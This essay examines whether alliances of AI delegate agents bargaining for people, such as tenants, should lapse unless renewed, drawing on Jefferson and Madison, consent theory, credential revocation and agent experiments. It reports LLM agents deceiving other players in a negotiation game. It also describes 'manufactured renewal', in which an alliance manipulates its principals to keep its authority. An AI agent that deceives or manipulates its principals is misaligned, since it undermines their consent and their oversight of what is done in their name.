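# Sunset clauses and periodic reconsent for alliances of AI agents

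## What is an alliance of AI agents, and what would it mean for one to lapse?

A sunset clause ends a law, a power or an agreement on a set date unless someone renews it. Legislatures write such clauses into statutes, and states sign treaties that run for a fixed number of years. Sunset clauses could also apply to AI agents, which are software systems, mostly built on large language models, that plan and act toward a goal with little supervision. People have started to let these agents buy, sell and negotiate for them. Agents that represent different people may find it useful to form a lasting alliance. They would then have standing power to bind the people they act for, and someone would have to decide whether that power continues until those people object or ends unless they renew it.

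Almost nobody has written about that choice. Economists have asked what happens to markets when software does the bargaining. Computer scientists have worked on how to revoke a running agent's permissions, and political thinkers have argued about expiring laws since Thomas Jefferson proposed that no law should outlive the generation that made it. The three groups barely refer to one another's work. An answer has to apply findings from one field to another, and no experiment has yet tested these inferences.

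### Principals, delegates and alliances

A *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf an AI agent acts. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) uses the word in nearly the same way, for anyone who deploys an agent, so a shop whose agent answers customers is as much a principal as the shopper. A *delegate* is an AI agent with authority to negotiate and act for one principal. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) defines delegation as splitting up a task and passing on authority, responsibility and accountability along with the work. It also discusses the principal-agent problem from economics, in which a representative may have its own aims or withhold information.

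An *alliance* is a standing arrangement in which delegates of different principals pool decisions or resources. A single sale between two delegates is not an alliance because it is not a standing arrangement. Nor is a swarm of agents that one company sets to work on one job, however large, because the agents all have the same principal.

Suppose 1,000 tenants in one city each have a delegate that knows the tenant's rent, the most the tenant would pay and how much the tenant would hate to move. On 1 January the delegates start bargaining as a group with the city's landlords, and every tenant has agreed to this for one year. That year is the *term*, the period for which consent holds before someone must renew it. The alliance can turn down an offer on everybody's behalf, or concede on rent in one building to get a boiler replaced in another.

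No single delegate had that second power, and it complicates consent. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) borrows Thomas Hobbes's distinction between the actor, who speaks, and the author, who owns the words, so what a delegate promises within its authority binds its principal. But Baronchelli argues that authority over each bargain does not extend to terms that emerge when thousands of agents deal with one another, such as going prices and conventions, which nobody decides on. An alliance is more deliberate, but it raises a similar problem. A tenant who told a delegate to get a good rent has not obviously agreed that it may sacrifice her rent for a neighbour's boiler. Principals therefore need to consent to the alliance separately. *Reconsent* is a fresh, explicit act by which a principal renews the alliance's authority.

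### Why delegates would ally

The case for alliances starts from transaction costs, the effort of finding a counterpart, haggling, writing the deal down and enforcing it. Ronald Coase argued that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their conflict privately if bargaining were easy, which it seldom is. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, imagines AI agents making it easy. Each person would have an agent that knows their preferences in detail and can negotiate for them with millions of other agents.

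Some of the essay's examples are alliances, though it doesn't call them that. In one, a developer wants to build in a neighbourhood, and the homeowners pool their agents in a "bargaining club". Each owner privately enters the lowest sum they would accept, and software combines the entries into one take-it-or-leave-it offer, so the developer doesn't have to negotiate with a hundred owners who could each hold out for more. In another, a factory proposes to increase its emissions, and the agents of 10,000 residents band together in a nanosecond to name a collective price. Residents of a poor district have little bargaining power individually, and organising has usually been too difficult for them to gain more.

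Transaction costs consist largely of learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and monitoring compliance. Shahidi and colleagues argue that AI agents may come to do these jobs at very low marginal cost. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, likewise expects agents to serve as "faithful representatives" that mobilise and negotiate for people. Shahidi and colleagues are more guarded about the result. They point to the job market, where many firms now receive several times as many applications as before because applying has become so easy. Similarly, if joining an alliance takes no effort, the landlords may face a hundred overlapping alliances that each claim to speak for the same building.

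None of this yet requires an alliance to last. Krier writes of "flash coalitions", and an alliance that forms for one bargain and then dissolves has no use for a sunset clause. But there is reason to expect some alliances to stay together. Krier concedes that constant renegotiation is expensive even for very capable AI and that markets need predictable rules, and expects agents to settle into stable arrangements on most issues. Tomašev and colleagues point out that the expected costs of delegating work differ between an agent with an established record and a stranger. Delegates that have already checked one another's honesty would save some effort by not starting again every year. A landlord also has less to fear from breaking a deal if the other side disbands as soon as it is signed, though this is an inference from ordinary bargaining that Krier does not make.

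The limiting case is a *merger*, in which one agent replaces several and serves all their principals. The computer engineer Wei Dai put the idea to a mailing list long before language models. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, starts from two companies that want to cooperate. They can trade, and pay for bargaining, enforcement and the opportunities they miss because each hides information from the other. Or they can merge, which avoids some of these costs but brings the permanent expense of keeping managers in line. Two AIs face the same choice on different terms. They can build a third AI that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions, the numerical scores by which each ranks outcomes:

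U = w × U₁ + (1 − w) × U₂

The AIs then transfer everything they own to the new AI. Each needs to verify only once, during construction, that the new AI pursues U. After that they have no manager to monitor, so Dai thought a whole society of AIs might merge into one.

Today's delegates run on language models, which have no written-out utility function to average, so the tenants could not order a merger in Dai's sense. They could have a cruder one, a single negotiator with 1,000 sets of instructions. Either kind of merger is a poor fit for a sunset clause. A merger saves effort because checking happens only once, and a sunset clause brings the checking back every year. If the merger lapsed, the tenants would also have no delegates, unless someone had kept the old ones. In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai noted that an AI that humans can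 shut down or alter seems unable to merge with one that they cannot. Agents without an expiry date might likewise refuse to merge with an agent that has one.

### What the experiments have tried

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, gave six agents a quiz question and let them sort themselves into teams. Two agents ran on GPT-4, two on Claude 3 Opus and two on Llama 3 70B, all available in 2024. In every round each agent considered whether to stay or move, and one agent could move. An episode ended when no agent preferred to move, which game theorists call Nash stability, or after 30 rounds. The study ran 400 episodes for each of six methods, 2,400 in total. The agents reached stability in 41.8% of episodes when prompted simply to state a preference and in 58.4% when prompted to reason step by step. They reached it in 73.2% when prompted to work through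 each team's skills, the gaps between them and the effort of coordinating. Random assignment produced a stable result 28.3% of the time.

Guo and colleagues value a team by taking the best score among its members on each skill, averaging those scores and subtracting a coordination cost of 0.15 × n^1.3 for n members, who split the result equally. In their worked example, a pair is worth 0.21, or about 0.10 each, and a trio 0.07, or about 0.02 each. The same formula gives the first of those agents 0.31 for working alone, so on these numbers no agent should join a team. Agents formed teams anyway, and Guo and colleagues tested stability by asking each agent three times whether it would rather be elsewhere. The 73.2% therefore mostly measures how consistently the agents answered, and is weak evidence that alliances form because they benefit their members. Guo and colleagues conclude that consistency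 matters more for stability than making the best choice. They also expect stability to fall as the number of agents grows, and suggest a layered structure above roughly 15 agents, far fewer than 1,000 tenants' delegates.

Keeping an alliance is a separate problem from forming one. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied both in a simplified version of the board game *Risk* for four players, each with a secret objective. Players could negotiate privately and make non-binding deals. Of more than 1,100 games, 82 had one human playing against three AI opponents. AI players kept 70.2% of their agreements and humans kept 65.4%. *Cooperate to Compete* describes humans as significantly less reliable in its abstract, but a gap of that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.43). Only Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model, was clearly more reliable than the humans, at 77.7%.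 Judging by its private reasoning, it also sent deceptive messages in 31.2% of its negotiations, compared with 20.2% for the AI players as a whole.

Agents that dealt with only one partner won 16.7% of their games, compared with 22.2% for agents free to deal with anyone, so loyalty was a disadvantage. But the rules make that likely, because only one player can win. Tenants' interests conflict less, since one tenant can get a lower rent without making another worse off.

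Neither experiment had principals, but Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a one-week marketplace among the AI company's staff, did. Its model Claude interviewed 69 employees, for less than ten minutes each, about what they wanted to sell and buy. Their delegates then struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without consulting them again. In parallel trial runs, some people had a weaker model as their delegate and got worse deals. The same broken bicycle sold for $38 with the weaker model and $65 with the stronger. People did not notice the difference, and their ratings of fairness were nearly identical. Of the 28 people who had the weaker model in one mixed run and the stronger model in another, 11 ranked the weaker model's results higher.

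This finding is the most awkward one for an alliance on a one-year term, because a tenant deciding in December whether to renew can see the rent the alliance got but not the rent a better one would have got. The delegates also knew little about their principals. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a sequel in which staff exchanged books, an agent that had chatted with its person for five minutes agreed with that person on 61% of pairs of books, compared with 50% for guessing.

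Both projects involved trades between individual agents. There seems to be no published experiment in which agents acting for real people keep an alliance going for months and then ask those people whether to continue it.

### Four rules for ending an alliance

The tenants could have agreed to any of four rules on 1 January.

1. *No end date, with a right to leave.* The alliance carries on indefinitely, and any tenant can withdraw at any time.
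2. *Automatic renewal.* The term ends on 31 December, and a new one begins the next day for every tenant who has not objected.
3. *Lapse unless renewed.* The term ends on 31 December, and the alliance keeps authority only from tenants who have reconsented by then.
4. *A fixed end with no renewal.* The alliance ends on 31 December whatever the tenants want.

A *lapse* is the ending of an alliance's authority because its term ran out without renewal, so only the third rule makes a lapse depend on what the tenants do. Under the first two, the alliance continues if the tenants say nothing. Both rest on *tacit consent*, which means consent inferred from the absence of objection. Automatic renewal adds a date, which provides an occasion to send a notice or change the terms. It is the usual rule for subscriptions, where inertia keeps many customers paying.

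The same delegates could get around the fourth rule, which looks the strictest, by forming a new alliance on 1 January with the same members and plans. If Krier is right that agents can reach agreements in nanoseconds, a landlord would not notice the gap. A fixed end is effective only with a rule about what counts as a new alliance, or a waiting period before the next one.

The third rule must also specify what happens when only some tenants renew, and who may renew for them. Suppose 600 tenants renew and 400 do not answer. The authority of the 400 could lapse while the other 600 carry on, or the whole alliance could end because too few replied. Both count as lapse, but the landlords would still face an alliance of 600 tenants in the first case and no alliance in the second. If a delegate may reconsent on its tenant's behalf under a general instruction to look after her housing, the alliance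 can continue without any reply from her, just as it does under the second rule.

### How authority ends in software

Once an alliance lapses at midnight on 31 December, it should no longer be able to commit its former members to anything, and software has to enforce this. An agent proves its authority with a credential, a signed piece of data that other systems check before acting on a request. Under OAuth, the common standard, a user approves a token that records what its holder may do and for how long. If the token expires on 31 December, nobody has to revoke it that day, because the landlords' systems check the date and reject any later request.

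Alliances strain this scheme because authority passes from one agent to another. A tenant authorises a delegate, the delegate authorises the alliance's negotiator, and the negotiator may pass the drafting of leases to yet another agent. In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) argue that OAuth suits such chains badly because a token's contents stay fixed after issue and each further link needs another token nested inside the last. They instead treat delegation as a contractual term, such as a condition that it "expires in 10 seconds", which the system re-evaluates whenever an agent asks to do something. The scope of authority may only narrow along the chain, a property known as attenuation. Extending this principle to time would give the tenants what they need, because no agent further down the chain could hold authority beyond the date in the tenant's own grant.

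Engineers also use short-lived credentials that a regular signal renews automatically, which limits the damage when a controlling program crashes. No principal takes part in the renewal, so it is not reconsent.

An end date deals with new requests, but work already under way is harder to handle. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of the field, note that a delegated agent can carry on after its parent has changed plans, and that a queued message can outlast the approval behind it. Suppose that on 30 December the alliance accepts a landlord's offer that raises one tenant's rent. The acceptance sits in the landlord's queue over the holiday, and the tenant does not renew consent to the alliance. On 2 January the landlord's system processes the acceptance and issues the lease.

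Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain that the usual signs of shutdown prove little. The last column of this table applies their analysis to the tenant.

| Sign of shutdown | What it establishes | What could still happen in January |
|---|---|---|
| The alliance's system acknowledges a cancellation | The system accepted or attempted the request | Agents further down the chain keep working, and the queued acceptance goes through |
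| The negotiating program has stopped | One process has ended | Scheduled jobs and other agents still carry its authority |
| The tenant's credential no longer works | Systems that check this credential refuse it | A second credential derived from it still works, or the landlord's system issues the lease without checking again |

Zhu and Wang also consider a shared worker that acts under two independent sources of authority, one of which ends. Shutting the worker down would be a mistake because the other source is still valid, but if left alone, it could use the second party's permission to finish the first party's work. The tenants' negotiator has 1,000 sources of authority, so it would face this problem every time one tenant left and the rest stayed.

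Their remedy first retires the departing principal's authority, so that nobody can issue new permissions under it. Every outside system that might still act on the old authority then installs a "fence", a check made just before an action is committed. Work that the remaining principals can support by themselves is explicitly switched to their authority. A coordinator matches each message between systems with a receipt and assembles the evidence, but it cannot declare the job done. A separate verifier checks the evidence and reports that the old authority is finished, that some of it is still live, or that the evidence is inconclusive. A timeout never counts as success. In their tests, an action scheduled before the shutdown still went through in two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that retired the authority without fences, but not in the runs that had fences. These were small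 tests with no outside providers. If a landlord's system allowed neither inspection nor a fence, the tenant would get an inconclusive result.

Some effects of an alliance continue even after a clean lapse. A lease from June remains valid, because the method only prevents future acts. The alliance's agents also still know what each tenant would pay, even after the agents' credentials expire.

### Manufactured renewal

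Under the third rule, an alliance continues only if its principals act, so its delegates, or the company that runs them, have a reason to influence the principals. A *manufactured renewal* is a renewal that principals give only because the alliance manipulated their information, options or feelings. In December, the alliance might send every tenant a report that compares the rent with an inflated forecast. The previous summer, it might have asked landlords for discounts that tenants lose if they leave. Or a delegate that has chatted with its tenant all year might tell her how sorry it would be to stop.

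This temptation takes a different form under the other rules. With automatic renewal, the alliance gains when tenants overlook the date, and with no end date, it gains when leaving is tedious. With a fixed end, there is nothing to renew, but the same delegates could spend December recruiting for a successor alliance.

The word "only" makes the definition hard to apply. If the tenants would also have renewed on honest figures, their renewal was not manufactured, even though the alliance lied to them. If an accurate report changes the mind of a tenant who had meant to leave, that is ordinary persuasion. Telling such cases apart requires judging what the tenant would have done otherwise, which she may not know herself. Changes to a tenant's options are even harder to judge. The tenant's bill would look the same whether a group discount disappeared because a smaller group has less bargaining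 power or because the alliance asked for a clause that makes leaving expensive.

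## Why should consent expire, and what did Madison reply to Jefferson?

A rule that ends an alliance unless its principals renew it needs a justification, because it requires some effort from contented tenants every December and gives the alliance a motive to manipulate them. The alternative is to let a tenant's agreement in January stand until she withdraws it.

The best-known argument for expiry concerns laws. Thomas Jefferson made it in Paris, where he was the American minister to France. He had missed the convention that drafted the United States Constitution, but he followed the ratification debate and discussed it with Thomas Paine and the Marquis de Lafayette, as Conner (2025) recounts in *Jefferson and Madison Letters*. In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter dated 6 September 1789, he argued that one generation has no right to bind another.

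### How Jefferson arrived at nineteen years

Jefferson's premise is "that the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the right to use something and enjoy what it produces, but not to burden it for whoever comes next. He called the premise self-evident, and few of his contemporaries would have objected. Sloan (1993), in *The Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living*, describes it as already a cliché, repeated by writers on natural law since at least the seventeenth century. The letter is famous because Jefferson used the premise to calculate how long a law may last.

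Jefferson began with a single landholder. When the man dies, his land reverts to society, and whoever gets it next, whether child or creditor, gets it under society's laws and not by natural right. So the man has no natural right to charge the land with debts that outlive him. If he did, he could use up several generations' worth of produce in his own lifetime, and the land would belong to the dead.

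Jefferson extended this to whole generations because he held that a society has no rights beyond the sum of its members' rights. He imagined people who are all born on the same day, come of age at 21 and die together 34 years later. At 21 they may bind themselves and their lands for 34 years, but at 54 for only one. A society can make an heir pay his father's debts because both men live under its laws. Jefferson compared two successive generations to two independent nations, with no such authority above them.

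Real generations overlap, so Jefferson needed a single figure that would hold at any time. He proposed that a contract should bind until most of the adults alive when it was made have died. He estimated this period from the French naturalist Buffon's table of 23,994 deaths. A society with that many births a year, and deaths at the ages in the table, would always contain 348,417 people over 21. Half of them would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which Jefferson rounded to 19 years. Including children would have given 24 years and 8 months, but children had not consented.

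Jefferson applied the result to public debt first. If the French kings had borrowed so much in Genoa that the interest took all the rents in France, he argued, the living French would not have to hand their country over to the Genoese, because they held it from nature and not from their predecessors. In another example, the lenders ask for nothing for 19 years and then collect 12⅝% of the original loan every year for ever, which is about 5% interest on the debt after 19 years of compounding. One generation would spend the money and leave the next to pay the whole debt. A limit of 19 years would make lenders more cautious and, he hoped, make wars harder to finance.

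Jefferson applied the same reasoning to laws and constitutions. He argued that their authority comes from the will of the people who made them and ends when most of those people have died. Enforcing a law after that, he wrote, is "an act of force, and not of right".

### Why a power of repeal is not enough

Jefferson argued that the power to repeal a law is no substitute for an expiry date, anticipating the objection that it leaves the living just as free. The two would be equivalent only if a majority could always get its way fairly and without obstruction, which he said no form of government allows. He wrote that the people cannot assemble themselves, their representatives are unequally chosen, bills must pass various checks, factions take over public councils, and bribery and private interest sway decisions. He concluded that a law with an end date is "much more manageable than one which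 needs a repeal".

This argument doesn't depend on anybody dying. It would apply just as well to a law passed last year by people who are all still alive and have changed their minds, which makes it much more useful for AI alliances than the mortality table. But it is incomplete as it stands. Suppose the obstacles are so great that no new act of any kind can pass. The default then decides everything:

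| | Most people want the law gone | Most people want to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| The law stands until someone repeals it | It stays against their will | It stays |
| The law ends unless someone renews it | It ends | It ends against their will |

Expiry keeps unwanted laws from persisting, but it can also let wanted laws lapse, so Jefferson needs a further premise to prefer it. He might hold that keeping an unwanted law does more harm than losing a wanted one, or that the people who benefit from a law are usually better organised than the people it burdens, and so better able to get a new act passed. The second premise is plausible for an alliance of AI agents, because the operator knows every member's address and has a direct interest in renewal, while a dissatisfied tenant may not know any other member.

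Another defence of Jefferson leaves practical obstacles aside. The philosopher Michael Otsuka finds it in Jefferson's comparison of generations to nations, as Agmon (2016) reports in *Could Present Laws Legitimately Bind Future Generations?* If a foreign country declared its laws valid in the United States but let Americans repeal them by majority vote, Americans would still deny that those laws had any authority over them. On this view, a right to reject something cannot give it authority it lacked from the start. By extension, an alliance that enrols a tenant without asking her gains no authority over her by letting her leave. The argument does not apply to an alliance that she joined knowingly.

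### Madison's objections

The letter took months to reach James Madison, who was by then in the new Congress. His answer, *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, is dated 4 February 1790. In it he called the idea "a great one" but explained why he did not think it would work. He separately considered constitutions, binding commitments such as debts, and ordinary laws, because he thought expiry would do different damage to each.

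A constitution that came up for renewal every 19 years would never grow old enough for people to revere it, and Madison thought that even the most rational government benefits from some prejudice in its favour. Regular revision might also create factions. And if the government would end unless people renewed it by a certain date, they might not act in time, which would leave the country in an interregnum, a period with no government.

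On debts, Madison disputed the principle itself. He argued that the living may own the earth in its natural state, but they also inherit what the dead built on it and owe something for those improvements. Some debts, such as those taken on to repel a conquest, benefit later generations as well as the living, because the evils of conquest would last for many generations. Others may mainly benefit later generations, and Madison thought the debt the United States then carried was perhaps one of them. Either kind might take more than nineteen years to repay. He thought justice required only that the living inherit no more in burdens than in benefits.

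Madison had practical objections to letting ordinary laws expire, and he thought them very strong. Most property rights depend on such laws. If legislators ever failed to renew them in time, the rights would vanish, and those who wanted the old distribution back would fight those who wanted a new one. Even the possibility of this would lower the value of property, which would fall further as the expiry date approached. People would have less reason to work steadily. The shrewd and enterprising would gain at everyone else's expense, presumably because they are quicker to profit from uncertainty.

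Madison also used Jefferson's best argument against him. Jefferson had argued that obstacles to legislation make repeal a poor protection against oppression. Madison replied that the same obstacles make renewal a poor protection against anarchy (the bottom right cell of the table above). Jefferson's letter does not address this problem.

Modern philosophers disagree about how bad the anarchy would be. Agmon contrasts Otsuka with Víctor Muñiz-Fraticelli, who expects a vote every 19 years to bring instability and perhaps violence, and to make long projects impossible. Otsuka replies that legislatures in Britain and Israel can already change their basic laws by simple majority and seldom make major reforms. He expects a strong bias towards the status quo, so each renewal would bring only small changes. If he is right, expiry is safe largely because people renew out of habit, which makes a renewal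 weaker evidence of what they want. Constitutions without an end date are not especially durable either. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, in *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, found that only half of them last more than 19 years, which happens to be the term Jefferson proposed.

Madison's objections do not apply equally to an alliance. Losing reverence matters little, because a tenant has no reason to revere her rent negotiator and may be better off without any prejudice in its favour. Factions are a more likely problem. Tenants whose membership is especially valuable to the rest, perhaps because they live in the hardest buildings to let, could threaten every December not to renew unless the alliance favoured them.

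The danger of an interregnum depends on what the tenants can fall back on. When a state's laws expire, there may be nothing to replace them, but when an alliance lapses, each tenant should still have her own delegate, which can negotiate her lease alone, if less effectively. The danger is closer to the one Madison feared if the alliance has completely taken over the delegates' work, or if the delegates have merged and no longer exist separately. Requiring alliances to leave their members' delegates in working order would therefore remove much of the objection. This is an inference, since nobody has yet watched such an alliance lapse.

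Madison's point about improvements applies here almost unchanged. Suppose the alliance accepts a higher rent in one building this year in return for a new boiler next year. If the tenants could let the alliance lapse in December and stop paying the higher rent, the landlord would lose the money promised in return for the boiler. A lapse should therefore end the alliance's power to make new bargains but leave existing ones in force. Madison's test should limit how much the alliance may promise in advance. An alliance would fail that test if it accepted a cash discount for today's tenants in exchange for ten years of higher rents.

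### When does silence count as consent?

Madison saw no way to avoid these difficulties except to let established laws rest on tacit consent. He admitted that this doctrine could be dangerous, but thought good institutions could limit the danger more easily than they could fix the problems caused by expiry.

Madison also suspected that no society could do without tacit consent. He argued that majority rule is not a law of nature, so a majority can bind a minority only if everyone has first agreed to be bound by majorities. People born later never made that agreement, so unless their silence counts as consent, either every law must be passed again unanimously whenever someone comes of age, or each newcomer must expressly accept majority rule. Madison meant to show that the alternative to tacit consent is absurd, and for a country it is. But express acceptance is the ordinary way to join an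 alliance. Software can show the rules to each new tenant and record the answer in a minute, so an alliance lacks the excuse that makes tacit consent seem unavoidable in a state.

The doctrine of tacit consent was already under attack when Madison relied on it. John Locke had argued that people consent to a government simply by being in its territory, which is too great a stretch of the word according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007). David Hume had objected in *Of the Original Contract*, about forty years before Jefferson and Madison wrote. He argued that silence can imply consent only where a person believes the matter depends on his choice, and that most people believe they owe allegiance by birth. Hume also argued that a poor artisan who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages has no real choice about leaving. To Hume,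 one might as well say that a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep, and would drown if he left, consents to the captain's rule by staying.

Hume did allow that a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its ruler and laws gives the truest tacit consent ever observed. A tenant who reads an alliance's rules before she joins, including a rule that silence in December means renewal, is in much the same position. The standard criticism of tacit consent doesn't apply to her, which is a serious argument against requiring reconsent. It does apply to a tenant whose delegate signed her up under a general instruction to look after her housing. She is closer to the man asleep on the ship, and how hard it would be for her to leave depends on whether landlords still make reasonable offers to people outside the alliance.

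Otsuka has tried to specify what would make silence binding. Bertram (2004) explains in *If the past is another country, how about a declaration of independence?* that Otsuka accepts Locke's idea that people can consent by staying, but only in a world very different from ours. Agmon lists the conditions. Resources must be distributed equally enough that everyone can afford to move, there must be enough different societies to choose from, and a body above the societies must settle their disputes and keep the distribution fair. For tenants, the equivalents would be an affordable exit, several competing alliances, and a regulator that stops the alliances from dividing the city among themselves.

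Agmon argues that a periodic vote is superfluous when these conditions hold, because staying already amounts to consent. When they fail, silence doesn't show consent, and a vote may not show much either. His example is a Palestinian citizen of Israel who never accepted the state's authority and votes only because a sympathetic representative would serve his interests. Similarly, a tenant with nowhere else to go may renew every December because leaving would be worse. If so, reconsent cannot make up for a lack of alternatives.

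But the dilemma leaves out the common case of people who could easily leave but have stopped thinking about it. By Hume's own test, a tenant who has forgotten that the alliance exists does not imagine that anything depends on her choice, so her silence isn't consent, however easy it is to leave. A sunset clause seems most useful here, because it makes people decide whether to stay when they would otherwise not notice they had the option to leave.

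Bertram raises the more radical possibility that a theory of consent that makes such demands is wrong, and that the authority of governments rests on something else. Hume thought so, and grounded the duty to obey in the usefulness of a stable system of laws. A state can use this argument because people need some government or other. The argument is much harder to make for an alliance of tenants' delegates, because people lived without one until recently. Without their consent, the alliance has little to justify its power over them.

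### May a people bind its successors?

Jefferson and Hume both imagined a generation that leaves all at once, but they drew opposite lessons from it. Hume wrote that if people succeeded one another like silkworms or butterflies, each new generation might choose its own government. But because someone dies and someone is born every hour, he argued, the young must mostly follow the path their fathers marked out to keep government stable. Jefferson treated this overlap between generations as a problem in arithmetic.

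Agmon argues that periodic renewal fails by Jefferson's own standard, because someone who comes of age a year after a constitution is renewed must wait 18 years to vote on it and until then lives under laws that other people chose. Agmon calls these people the "lost generation". Renewal every four years would shorten the wait but make the upheavals more frequent. He also argues that even people who can vote may not have consented. On a theory of consent, a majority's decision binds a person only if she has first agreed to be bound by the result, and some people never agree to that, whether or not they vote. He concludes that Jefferson's scheme doesn't provide legitimacy through consent, whatever other merits it may have.

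Jefferson's scheme fits a voluntary association better than a country, because neither difficulty has to arise in an alliance. A tenant who joins in June consents in June, so no newcomer has to be bound without consenting. If only some tenants renew, the alliance can continue with just those tenants, so the majority doesn't have to make a minority stay.

The legal theorist Jed Rubenfeld rejects the whole approach. In *Freedom and Time* he argues that a nation governs itself by making commitments and living up to them over time, and that the will of the people at one moment is a poor model of democracy. He thinks an individual's freedom also extends into the past and the future. His argument has some force even for tenants. A group that wants a landlord to renovate 20 buildings over ten years must be able to commit itself, and members who reconsider everything each December may never get the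 renovation. But the argument supports long commitments to particular projects more than an open-ended power to make new commitments.

Some philosophers have questioned whether the dead can rule anybody, since they can no longer enforce their commands. Magaña and González-Ricoyn (2025) answer that present officials act as intermediaries for past lawmakers, who tried to guide the future. The officials accept the inherited rules as reasons for action and have the power to enforce them. In an alliance, software could play the officials' role. The founding tenants write a rule for trading rent against repairs, the delegates apply it, and ten years later it still governs people who never met the founders. Judges can reinterpret an old rule when it starts to look foolish, but a delegate that follows its instructions closely might keep applying the rule until someone rewrites those instructions.

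### What could set the term for an alliance?

Mortality cannot justify making consent expire after a year, because almost everyone who joins an alliance on 1 January will be alive on 31 December. Jefferson never claimed that the living need protection from their own promises. His imaginary 21-year-olds could bind themselves for 34 years, and as late as 1824 he wrote to John Cartwright that a generation may bind itself for as long as its majority lives. Taken literally, his theory of rights would let 1,000 tenants sign up for two decades.

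A natural substitute for deaths is turnover, since tenants move away and others take their place. If a fraction r of the members leaves each year, and everyone is equally likely to go, the share of original members left after t years is (1 − r)^t. It falls to one half when

t = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − r)

| Members leaving each year | Years until half the original members are gone | Original members left out of 1,000 after five years |
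|---|---|---|
| about 3.6% (equivalent to Jefferson's 18 years 8 months) | 18.7 | about 830 |
| 10% | 6.6 | 590 |
| 20% | 3.1 | 328 |
| 30% | 1.9 | 168 |

These figures assume that the alliance stays the same size. If 10% of members leave each year but membership grows by 20% a year, the original members are a minority after about 2.4 years. The figures also assume that everyone is equally likely to leave, which can make the original majority seem to end too early. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 flats house students who change every year, and the other 700 tenants never move. Turnover is 30%, but the original members remain a majority permanently. An alliance that used this method would have to count its remaining original members rather than estimate their number from yearly turnover.

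A deeper difficulty is that newcomers to an alliance agree to it when they join. In Jefferson's France, newcomers were born under the old laws, so consent to those laws shrank as the people who had agreed to them died. An alliance that has replaced all its founders may still have the consent of every member. Turnover reduces consent only where membership passes on without a fresh agreement. For example, a new tenant might inherit a delegate along with the flat, or a company might remain a principal long after the managers who signed up have left.

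Turnover does erode support for the rules, because newcomers accepted them as a package they had no part in writing. Jefferson later proposed a remedy that suits this problem better than expiry. In the *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to Samuel Kercheval* of 1816, he wanted Virginia's constitution to provide "a solemn opportunity" to revise it every nineteen or twenty years, so that it would pass from one generation to the next "with periodical repairs". Some American states now do something similar, asking voters at intervals whether to call a constitutional convention. If the people fail to act, the existing constitution stays in force, so there is no interregnum. Tenants could have both a yearly decision by each member on whether to stay and a vote on the rules every few years.

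In the same letter, Jefferson warned that the real difficulty with such a vote would be collecting the people's voice. If private persons called meetings in large districts, few would attend, and someone might report the result falsely. He wanted to divide the counties into wards small enough for every citizen to attend, each with an official who would take a simple yes or no and pass it on. AI delegates could poll 1,000 tenants within minutes, but they belong to the alliance the tenants are voting on. Unless the tenants can reach one another through a channel the alliance doesn't control, they are not much better able to assemble on their own than Jefferson's Virginians were.

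Jefferson also argued in 1816 that institutions must be revised to keep pace with discoveries, opinions and circumstances. Keeping the old ones, he said, is like making a man wear the coat that fitted him as a boy. He did not advocate constant change, and thought people should put up with moderate imperfections because they learn to work around them. This reason for revision applies even to people who are still alive and still members. A tenant who joined when she had a secure job and no children may want something quite different from her landlord three years later, while her delegate may still be bargaining for what she wanted when she joined. It also suggests a much shorter term than turnover does, since a tenant's income or family can change within a single lease.

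The agents can also change during a term, which no eighteenth-century argument covers. The company that runs a delegate may replace the underlying model several times before the term ends. The tenant's representative then keeps its name and authority but has different skills, and perhaps a different willingness to sacrifice her interests on rent for a neighbour's boiler. In Anthropic's marketplace experiment, people with the weaker model got worse deals and did not notice, so a tenant can't be expected to detect a replacement from the results. If she consented to a particular representative, a sufficiently different model needs her consent again.

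A rule requiring reconsent after any important change would suit both of these grounds better than a fixed date. But someone would have to decide which changes are important. When the change is a new model, the company that installed it would normally decide, and it has every reason to call the change a routine update. A fixed date doesn't depend on the company's judgement, although a tenant whose delegate changed in February would have to wait until December to be asked about it.

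## What happens when laws and powers carry an expiry date?

The United States never adopted Jefferson's nineteen-year limit, but expiry dates were common in American lawmaking well before he proposed it. According to Gersen's *Temporary Legislation* (2007), a history and defence of such laws, most colonial legislatures had standing committees by the mid-1770s to report on temporary laws that needed renewing. Madison objected to Jefferson's plan to make every law expire, but he had supported expiry dates for some laws. At the Constitutional Convention, he expected that lawmakers would limit how long a law lasted in doubtful cases, so that it would need renewal instead of repeal. In 1789, months before Jefferson wrote his letter, Madison told the First Congress that a tax law of unlimited duration offended republican principles, and he won an end date for the Impost Act, which taxed imports.

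Some members of that Congress thought the power to repeal a law was enough. Elbridge Gerry answered that the president or a single house could block a repeal. Any one of the House, the Senate and the president can keep a permanent law in force (unless two thirds of both houses override the president), but all three must agree to renew a temporary one.

### Armies for two years at a time

The Constitution has its own sunset clause. Congress may raise armies, but it may not appropriate money for them for more than two years. Alexander Hamilton defended this limit in *Federalist 26*, an essay supporting ratification. He argued that legislators would have to "deliberate upon the propriety of keeping a military force on foot" at least every two years and vote in front of their constituents. He also expected the opposition party to rouse the public each time and warn people if the majority meant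 to go too far.

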